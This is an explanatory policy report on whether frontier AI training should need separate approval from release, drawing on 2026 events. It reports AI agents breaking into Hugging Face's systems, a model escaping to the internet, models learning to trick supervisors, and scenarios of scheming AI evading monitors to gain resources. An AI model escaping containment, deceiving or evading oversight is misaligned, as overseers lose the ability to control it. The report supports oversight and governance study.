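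Amodei's thresholds are based on capabilities, which a regulator can only forecast before training. The proposal is therefore easier to apply at a checkpoint during a run than at the start. The regulator could block further training of a model that had crossed a threshold, but it would need to be confident in a forecast to stop a run from starting.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. This is evidence that a leading company can delay a run while it improves its safeguards. However, Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, so the case doesn't show whether a company would accept an outsider's refusal, which would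 be harder.

The AI commentator thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments, but doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. A developer could write a report that satisfied the rules and keep its real assessment separate. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California law and uses another in practice. The regulator would therefore need direct access to checkpoints and internal records, and the expertise to judge them.

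### The case for prohibition

The designs above all let a regulator approve some runs, but a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar argues that slowing development is not enough, and that nobody should build AI too powerful for people to control.

The worked example in the previous section gives this argument some support, because the release test had to be more reliable when the possible damage was greater. If the damage could be human extinction, a regulator might never have enough evidence to trust its test, and refusing every application would then be safer. A powerful model could also escape or deceive its developers before any release test. Common Dreams mentions warnings from people in the industry that the newest models are learning to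 trick their supervisors.

Amodei rejects a ban or a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would be great, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be built safely. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country took part. If Amodei says yes, they disagree mainly about international enforcement. If he says no, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and an agreement with China would not resolve that disagreement.

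A prohibition would also need some of the same procedures as a permit. Before there was a model to test, officials would have to decide which planned runs might produce a superintelligent one. A fixed computation limit would be easy to apply, but it would forbid some harmless models and might still allow a dangerous one. A limit based on capabilities would fit the purpose of the ban better, but officials could apply it only after some of the training had taken place.

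### What existing law requires

In December 2026, neither EU nor US law required developers to get permission before training a frontier model. Lawmakers had required them to notify authorities or publish their safety plans, and one vetoed bill would have required them to take precautions before training began.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will cross it. The second condition makes the deadline much earlier for the example model, because the developer would already know from its plan that the model would cross the threshold. At its fastest training speed, the model would pass 10^25 FLOP about nine days into a three-week pretraining run. If the two weeks began only then, the notice could arrive after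 pretraining had finished.

The Commission cannot use this notice to stop the run. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply, including testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the weights. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers are also expected to run lighter tests at chosen points during development. But the Act generally does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, and the Commission's strongest powers over these models are to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

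California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law also covers a company that has only begun such a run and intends to use that much computation, so it can apply before the model is finished. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require an equivalent review before they decide to start training.

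The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the training process, who held the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The lower threshold reflected the greater danger a fairly small model might pose if it specialised in biology.

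California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have come closest to separate rules for training and use. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and add safeguards, and it could not have gone ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer itself would have decided whether to proceed at each stage, though the state could have sued it afterwards.

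| Law | Status | Computation threshold | Main duty around training | Covers the example model? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Notify the Commission | Yes |
| SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Publish and follow a safety framework, if revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| US order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Report plans, security and test results | No |
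| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million | Prepare security, shutdown and a safety protocol | No |

According to AI Central's *Free to Build*, the US order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to models for up to 30 days before wider release, so it concerned models that already existed rather than training runs that had not started. China's 2023 rules on generative AI likewise focus on services for the public, and exclude research and development that does not offer such a service.

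A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency and incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes it as "a visibility bill at heart", although it also includes independent audits and an emergency authority. The bill would override state law in three areas but leave states free to regulate deployment. One reason to treat training differently, according to an article in Lawfare, is that companies do not train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's training rules could change the product people use throughout the country.

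### Does computation predict danger?

Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. *Certified Safe* gives an example of how quickly size can become misleading. Gopher, the best model of 2021 on a widely used knowledge test, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion beat it.

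Researchers have nevertheless become better at predicting some abilities from the amount of computation used in training. They have usually forecast a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, because performance on practical tasks seemed too unpredictable. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple formula could predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from the amount of computation, provided the developer keeps the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. The logarithm of accuracy then follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation shrinks its magnitude by a constant factor.

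As a made-up example, suppose this factor is one half and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 50% of the answers right. The formula would predict about 71% at 10^25 FLOP and 84% at 10^26. A regulator could compare a forecast like this with the scores of early checkpoints and ask for an explanation if they differed.

The result weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable, but Krajewski and colleagues forecast performance only on tests that already exist, so it does not show that danger can be predicted. A regulator may be most worried about an ability that nobody has thought to measure, or one that appears only after further training with software tools. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can also differ greatly in risk if one developer includes detailed material on viruses in the training data and the other removes it.

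This problem is less serious for a permit system if the regulator uses computation to choose which plans to review rather than to decide which ones to approve. Choosing plans for review requires only a rough connection between computation and danger, because an unnecessary review takes time and money but need not stop a harmless model. In its comments on a draft report by a California working group, LawAI compares thresholds with a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. Driving does not suddenly become much more dangerous at 66, but governments still need to set a limit somewhere.

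Computation alone is a much worse basis for approval, because all plans above the threshold would look equally risky to the regulator. Dangerous models below the threshold would also escape review. In the worked example, when a quarter of dangerous models did their damage before release, a forecast had to identify about 65% of dangerous models to be worth using. If a quarter of dangerous models never reached the threshold, a review that identified 80% of the dangerous plans submitted to it would catch only 60% of dangerous models overall, below the 65% needed.

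One response is to combine a compute threshold with a capability test. According to thezvi's *RTFB*, a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy would have placed systems trained with at least 10^24 FLOP in a middle tier, and moved them to a higher one if they had a seriously dangerous capability or were near the frontier. thezvi thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. The example model would clearly have reached the middle tier, and might well have reached the higher one despite falling short of 10^26. But capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, so before training the developer would again have to rely on a forecast.

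### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models using perplexity, a measure of how well a model has learned, and use it to help set shared safety standards. Perplexity could supplement a measure of how much computation went into a model.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens

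perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the average loss.

The abilities in the table come from Free Press Journal's account of Pachocki's post. The middle column shows each figure converted to a typical probability for the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

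| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI reports or expects |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Models gain transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | An upgraded model begins to solve long-standing mathematical problems |
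| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | OpenAI expects new abilities but does not know which |

Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki said nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at each level, and that OpenAI might not be testing for the next ones. He proposed a series of common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The first might stay in place until researchers had a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

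Unlike a computation threshold, a perplexity limit would account for better training methods as well as larger budgets. If a developer got the same result from half the computation, the model would still reach the limit. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an employee of the testing organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, preferred a perplexity limit to one based on computation alone for this reason.

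However, the measure can miss large gains in ability. Mint's *Explained* lists Pachocki's own reservations, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, even though post-training and reasoning had made the newer model much stronger. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of that progress.

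Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,250 shorter ones, the first model's log-perplexity is 1.0 and the second's is 0.8. A regulator could avoid this by dividing the loss by the number of characters, but the score would still depend on the choice of text. A developer approaching a limit would have an incentive to choose text that its model predicted badly, so the regulator would need to supply the evaluation data and keep it secret.

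A third difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, because some of what people write is impossible to predict. Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly as models approach that minimum, and each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals could then allow larger and larger jumps in ability between reviews.

Perplexity would be most useful during a run. A developer could forecast the model's final perplexity in its application, and the regulator could compare that forecast with the score at each checkpoint. A permit could require the developer to stop when the model reached the agreed limit, even if the run had used less computation than planned. The regulator would still need a computation threshold or similar rule to decide who had to apply.

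The proposal was still unfinished in November. Sam Altman endorsed it, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If developers chose a limit of 0.70, they would be guarding against abilities they could not yet name. They would also have to agree on what monitoring was good enough before anyone could go further.

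## How companies set one bar for training and another for release

Where no law requires a permit for training, the closest substitute is a rule the developer writes for itself. Most large developers have published such rules in documents they call safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take if a model has them.

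Some frameworks cover only training or only release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but only six do both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions only for release, Magic and Nvidia have them only for development, and Cohere has neither. These counts don't reflect how demanding each condition is. Meta, for example, promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the risk "cannot be mitigated", so it would first have to conclude that no safeguard would work.

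### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, used one risk scale for decisions about both training and release. The company graded each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the rule, which MediaNama quotes, OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore keep training a model that scored high, but could not release it.

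The looser limit on training makes sense if far fewer people can access a model in the laboratory than after release. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate thresholds but warned that testers never discover everything that internet users will later get a model to do. This is a reason to set the release threshold with some margin.

OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time its effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation. Doublings take longer late in a run, so if methods stay the same, up to half of the example model's pretraining, or about ten days, could pass between two tests. Reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI's troubles in 2026 arose, would then add only a twelfth to the computation,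 so it might finish without triggering another test.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four grades with two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented ones.

| Framework | Level | May OpenAI release the model? | May OpenAI develop it further? |
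|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, risk with safeguards in place | Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| | High | No | Yes |
| | Critical | No | No |
| 2025, capability | High | With sufficient safeguards | With security controls |
| | Critical | With sufficient safeguards | With sufficient safeguards |

The levels in the two versions are not equivalent. In 2023 OpenAI graded the risk that remained after adding safeguards. Since 2025 it has first measured what the model can do and then decided whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That phrase leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement.

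Training and release also need different kinds of safeguards. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests gives some protection against misuse by customers, but someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. A High model therefore needs security controls during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind bases its rules on critical capability levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, the version METR compared, each marks the lowest ability at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company also sets alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, internal councils review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.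 DeepMind therefore decides in advance when it will act but not exactly what it will do, so the same alert could lead to tighter security in one case and a halt in another.

Anthropic's earlier policy paired each capability threshold with required safeguards, and the company pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate ones in place. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0, which dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

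Anthropic had earlier given up its general promise to pause, but Mathur reports that by late 2026 it had raised the level of safety and security it required before training its next generation of models, and had delayed a training run to meet that level. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to what it would do.

### OpenAI's holds in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

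No regulator ordered the hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during it, partly to collect the evidence it wanted before starting its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company also let some work on Astra, its next model, go ahead in upgraded environments but kept much of the rest on hold.

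The hold had some basis in a published rule. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, at which the company's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence. A threshold of this kind requires that, because a model may already have been dangerous for weeks by the time testers are certain.

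Each piece of work had to meet new security and monitoring requirements before it could resume. OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said staff would have to wait however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Under one requirement, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If the alert pointed to a serious security breach, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

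OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered. For the example model, generating text takes about a fifth of the computation in reinforcement learning, so monitoring would add about 4% to the computation for that stage. The real figure would probably be higher, because chips tend to work less efficiently when generating text than when training. OpenAI also reported substantial engineering work and significant delays to its research. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

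The second halt began 23 days later, after a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour. But the company's upgrades to its test security after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

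Some reports give the wrong date for this incident. A syndicated story on NDTV puts it on 2 September, while IT之家, working from OpenAI's later account, gives 20 September and says the halt lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, so only the later date fits an 11-day halt.

This halt was broader than the one in August because it also covered the use of frontier models inside the company. OpenAI resumed after investigating the incident, tightening its controls and barring internet access during frontier training. It also began searching for other ways out of its isolated computing environments. The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI may have had other protections against them, but the finding suggests its own investigation had missed some weaknesses.

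### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic's delay from November to January came at an earlier stage, before pretraining had begun. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei treated it separately from release delays. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some finished models and limited the internal use of another.

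The delay covered one large run. Smaller internal research continued and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic planned to use the extra weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The company said it had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but the number of fixes alone is weak evidence of whether a capable attacker could still get in.

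Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He did not publish a test for ending the delay, so outsiders will have no standard against which to check any statement by Anthropic that it is satisfied.

The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that outsiders cannot check the dates either, since only Anthropic knew when the run was originally due to start. But on 26 October, before its stock market listing, Anthropic had told investors in a regulatory filing that it was delaying pretraining of a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented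 the delay for the essay.

At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, leaving 10,000 chips idle would cost about $11 million over OpenAI's 11-day hold and about $40 million over Anthropic's six-week hold. Both companies could use their chips for other work, so the larger loss is probably time. Amodei said the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up much of a lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

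Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while its most capable models were still on hold, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a reinforcement learning run should start or continue. The guidelines describe an early form of safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the same method before deployment, while the model is still changing.

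The argument has to cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training** should make the model less likely to misbehave. Developers repair flawed training tasks so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating, and track whether it recognises that it is being tested.
- **Containment** limits what a misbehaving model can reach. Developers use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox and the systems around it, then close any gaps they find.
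- **Monitoring** should catch what gets past the other two. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox 100 times during a run. If containment stops 99% of attempts, one succeeds on average. If monitoring catches 90% of escapes, the developer should expect to miss about one escape every ten runs. To be 95% confident that containment stops at least 99% of attempts, testers would have to try about 300 times without success. Those attempts would also have to resemble what the model might try later in training, when it is more capable.

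The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If the model found a flaw that worked every time, all 100 attempts could succeed. Monitoring would still probably catch the first or second, and an automatic pause would prevent the rest. But if the model had also learned to hide from the monitor, both protections would fail together. A good safety case has to include a search for weaknesses like this that several protections share.

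Under OpenAI's procedure, a member of another team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument for a training run and estimating the risk independently, as 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team has to respond before senior leaders review the case, and any one of those leaders can veto the run. If a new vulnerability later undermines the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

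The guidelines are also meant to change staff incentives. The leaders of a training run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Otherwise, a team might treat the safety case as paperwork to get through before the next run.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would not have applied to a decision like Anthropic's, which concerned pretraining. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi doubts that even full implementation would be enough, but considers the approach far better than what developers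 were doing at the time.

By November OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. It required any research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). How well this requirement works still depends on how carefully reviewers read the safety cases.

### OpenAI's three-stage review

On 18 November, OpenAI explained how it reviews a model before moving it from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. Reviewers consider whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what it can access.

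During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. Once the model is in use, it needs wider access to do practical work, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software. A model could therefore be safe enough to keep training in a sandbox but not to work on an employee's computer.

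The 2023 framework applied two limits to one risk score, whereas the three-stage review uses different evidence at each stage. Proof that a sandbox works might justify more training, but it is weak evidence of how the model will behave outside the sandbox. The outcomes can also differ. For example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to users but hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning.

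A review between stages does not determine whether training should begin. The safety case covers that decision for reinforcement learning, but the November description includes no comparable check before pretraining. That gap may matter more in future. The UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

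### Did the companies set the standard in advance?

Companies had done more to decide in advance when to worry than when to resume work. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before Astra approached it, but it wrote many of the detailed requirements for resuming work only after the Hugging Face attack, while its researchers were waiting to continue. It revised those requirements after the second incident.

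Writing new requirements after an incident is often sensible, because the incident may have exposed a weakness that nobody had thought to test for. A developer that kept to its old checklist could restart with the same weakness. But a developer that sets the standard while a delay is costing it money may set it too low, much as Justice Douglas feared a regulator would be lenient with a finished reactor. A standard written before the incident is harder to lower without anyone noticing.

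OpenAI could reduce this problem by setting some requirements before a run begins, such as how many escape attempts the sandbox must withstand, how quickly staff must answer alerts, and which results would end the run. After an incident, it could add requirements but not remove any. The September guidelines already do some of this by setting deadlines for alerts and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. But senior leaders still have to judge whether the whole argument is convincing.

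A model got past OpenAI's containment within a month of the August restart, so the restart requirements had missed at least one serious weakness. Monitoring then led to a quick second halt, as intended. One incident is not enough to tell whether the August standard was careless or simply unable to catch every mistake.

### Keeping a promise while rivals train

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to one that does not. Let b be the value it places on the safety it gains by pausing, c the cost of falling behind if its rival keeps training, and p the probability that the rival pauses too. If a joint pause costs it nothing, the company is better off pausing when

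b > (1 − p)c

If b is 1 and c is 3, pausing is worthwhile only if the company believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will also pause. A large lead makes c smaller. If c falls to 0.8, pausing is worthwhile whatever the rival does.

This helps explain Anthropic's change of policy in February. A promise to pause only with a significant lead is easier to keep, because it applies when the company has little to lose by pausing. It also covers the case where the company is likely to have the most capable model. But if the leading developers are usually only a few months apart, each could decide its lead is too small, and nobody would have to pause.

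OpenAI's 2025 framework has a different exception, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

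The exception depends on a rival's release, which everyone can see, but companies find it much harder to tell how carefully a rival is training. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It therefore had to guess the value of p in the formula.

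Companies can match each other's restraint more easily on releases than on training, because each can see whether the other has released a model. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, could respond by holding back its own next large model for a while. Outside evaluators might eventually provide similar assurance about training. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

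OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026, so competition does not make restraint impossible. Some of the benefit of pausing is commercial or legal. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. Amodei argues that responsible practices also help a company recruit, and that competitors copy those practices when they lose candidates, which he calls a "Race to the Top". However, Anthropic kept launching products while it delayed the training run, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November, so its restraint had not yet cost it much in sales.

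Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. He wants the law to require precautions from every frontier developer, which would raise p without anyone having to trust a competitor. He is open to limits on computing power for AI research, but would rather block training until safeguards catch up, because that would give developers a reason to improve them quickly.

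California's SB 53 gives published promises some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. But a company can still drop a promise if it publishes the revised framework and explains the change. A framework's coverage may also be narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the definitions of frontier models in Californian and EU law, applies its risk procedures to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A promise about training that appears only in another document may therefore be harder to enforce.

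## Use inside the company before release

If a developer needs one approval to train a model and another to release it, its staff can have the model write code, run experiments and work in company systems once training ends, without any outsider's agreement. This can go on for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The oldest was still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, at least three months after its training ended.

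In the worked example, if 30% of dangerous models do their damage before release, the project has an expected value of −0.36 even with a good release test. Adding a check before internal use that stopped half of the models that would do early damage would raise the value to +0.84, or to +0.48 if the check also wrongly blocked 10% of safe models. Even a mediocre third gate would therefore be worth having if enough of the harm came before release.

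### Why internal use carries its own risks

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company's staff often use a model with fewer safeguards and more access than the version customers get. Researchers may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request and may be able to read private code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. Employees can also change the instructions that govern the model's behaviour, so they could cause it to do harm, either deliberately or through carelessness.

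A company that uses a model internally before release knows who its users are and can watch everything they do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system looked for slower-moving problems afterwards. It flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. These precautions are substantial, but the number of blocked actions does not show how many harmful ones the monitor missed.

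### Two threat scenarios

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues first argue that a model that can do AI researchers' jobs gives an AI company a large commercial advantage, because those researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. The leading company can use its best model to get further ahead, and may then prefer to keep it from customers and competitors.

In one scenario, the company loses control of such a model. The model is "scheming", meaning it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company doesn't notice and uses the model for AI research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers. This work gives the model access to more and more of the company's resources, which it can use for its own goals while avoiding detection.

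The other scenario could happen even with an obedient model. AI speeds up the company's research so much that it gains abilities far beyond anything the government or the public knows about. Whoever controls the company could then build up economic and political power unnoticed, and democratic institutions could weaken gradually or collapse suddenly. Testing for scheming would not prevent this, because a perfectly obedient model would be even more useful to the people in control. To prevent it, outsiders would have to know what the company had built.

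Stix and colleagues developed these scenarios by reasoning from published material, and they acknowledge that there is little public information about how companies use their models internally. Their work therefore gives reasons to take the scenarios seriously but no estimate of how likely they are. They also reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and the literature on seven other hazardous fields, including biological agents, pesticides and experimental aircraft.

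Events in 2026 support some steps of the argument better than others. Companies did use their best models for AI research, and outsiders had trouble seeing the effect. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress had barely sped up, but that the unreleased models rule this out. There is less evidence that companies kept their best models from customers for competitive reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI cited safety when they held models back, and Anthropic announced two new models in November. Models also escaped from test and training environments, which is evidence of weak containment but not of a model with a long-term hidden plan.

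### What the law says about internal use

Many laws apply when a company "deploys" a model. Stix and colleagues found that in most of the texts they examined, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. But they were asking what the words could mean, and a court might interpret them more narrowly.

Kwon and Casper examined fewer texts in more detail. They compared four sets of rules passed or proposed in 2025, as they stood in January 2026, and looked for three weaknesses: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators who lack information. They found all three, to varying degrees, in each set.

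| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What the developer provides | A gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably | Safety framework, incident reports, and a detailed report once the model is on the market | The developer decides which changes are "material" |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly summaries on internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | "Extensively" has no definition |
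| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Quarterly summaries on internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours | "Extensively" has no definition |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Not enforceably | Code, data and weights on request | Enforcement begins only with external release |

SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state confidential summaries. The state does not receive the underlying test data, and nobody independently checks the summaries. Some duties depend on whether the company uses the model "extensively", but the law does not specify whether, for example, daily use by 50 researchers would count. Each company can therefore interpret the word itself until a court or regulator disagrees.

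New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Kwon and Casper say it closely resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires developers to register. From registration, the state learns which companies to watch, but not which models they use internally. Kwon and Casper found no protection for whistleblowers in the New York law, whereas SB 53 protects some employees. This difference matters more for internal use than for a public product, because employees may be the only people who see something go wrong.

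Whether European law covers internal use is more open to dispute. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to describe an internal coding agent. But it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and generally excludes research and development before a product reaches the market. A developer could argue that a model helping to design its successor falls under these exemptions. A regulator could reply that the same model also writes code for ordinary products, so research is not its sole purpose. Kwon and Casper consider the scientific exemption narrow, but say only that the text "suggests" internal use is covered. Even if it is, the developer must provide the detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. Until then, the main document is the developer's general safety framework.

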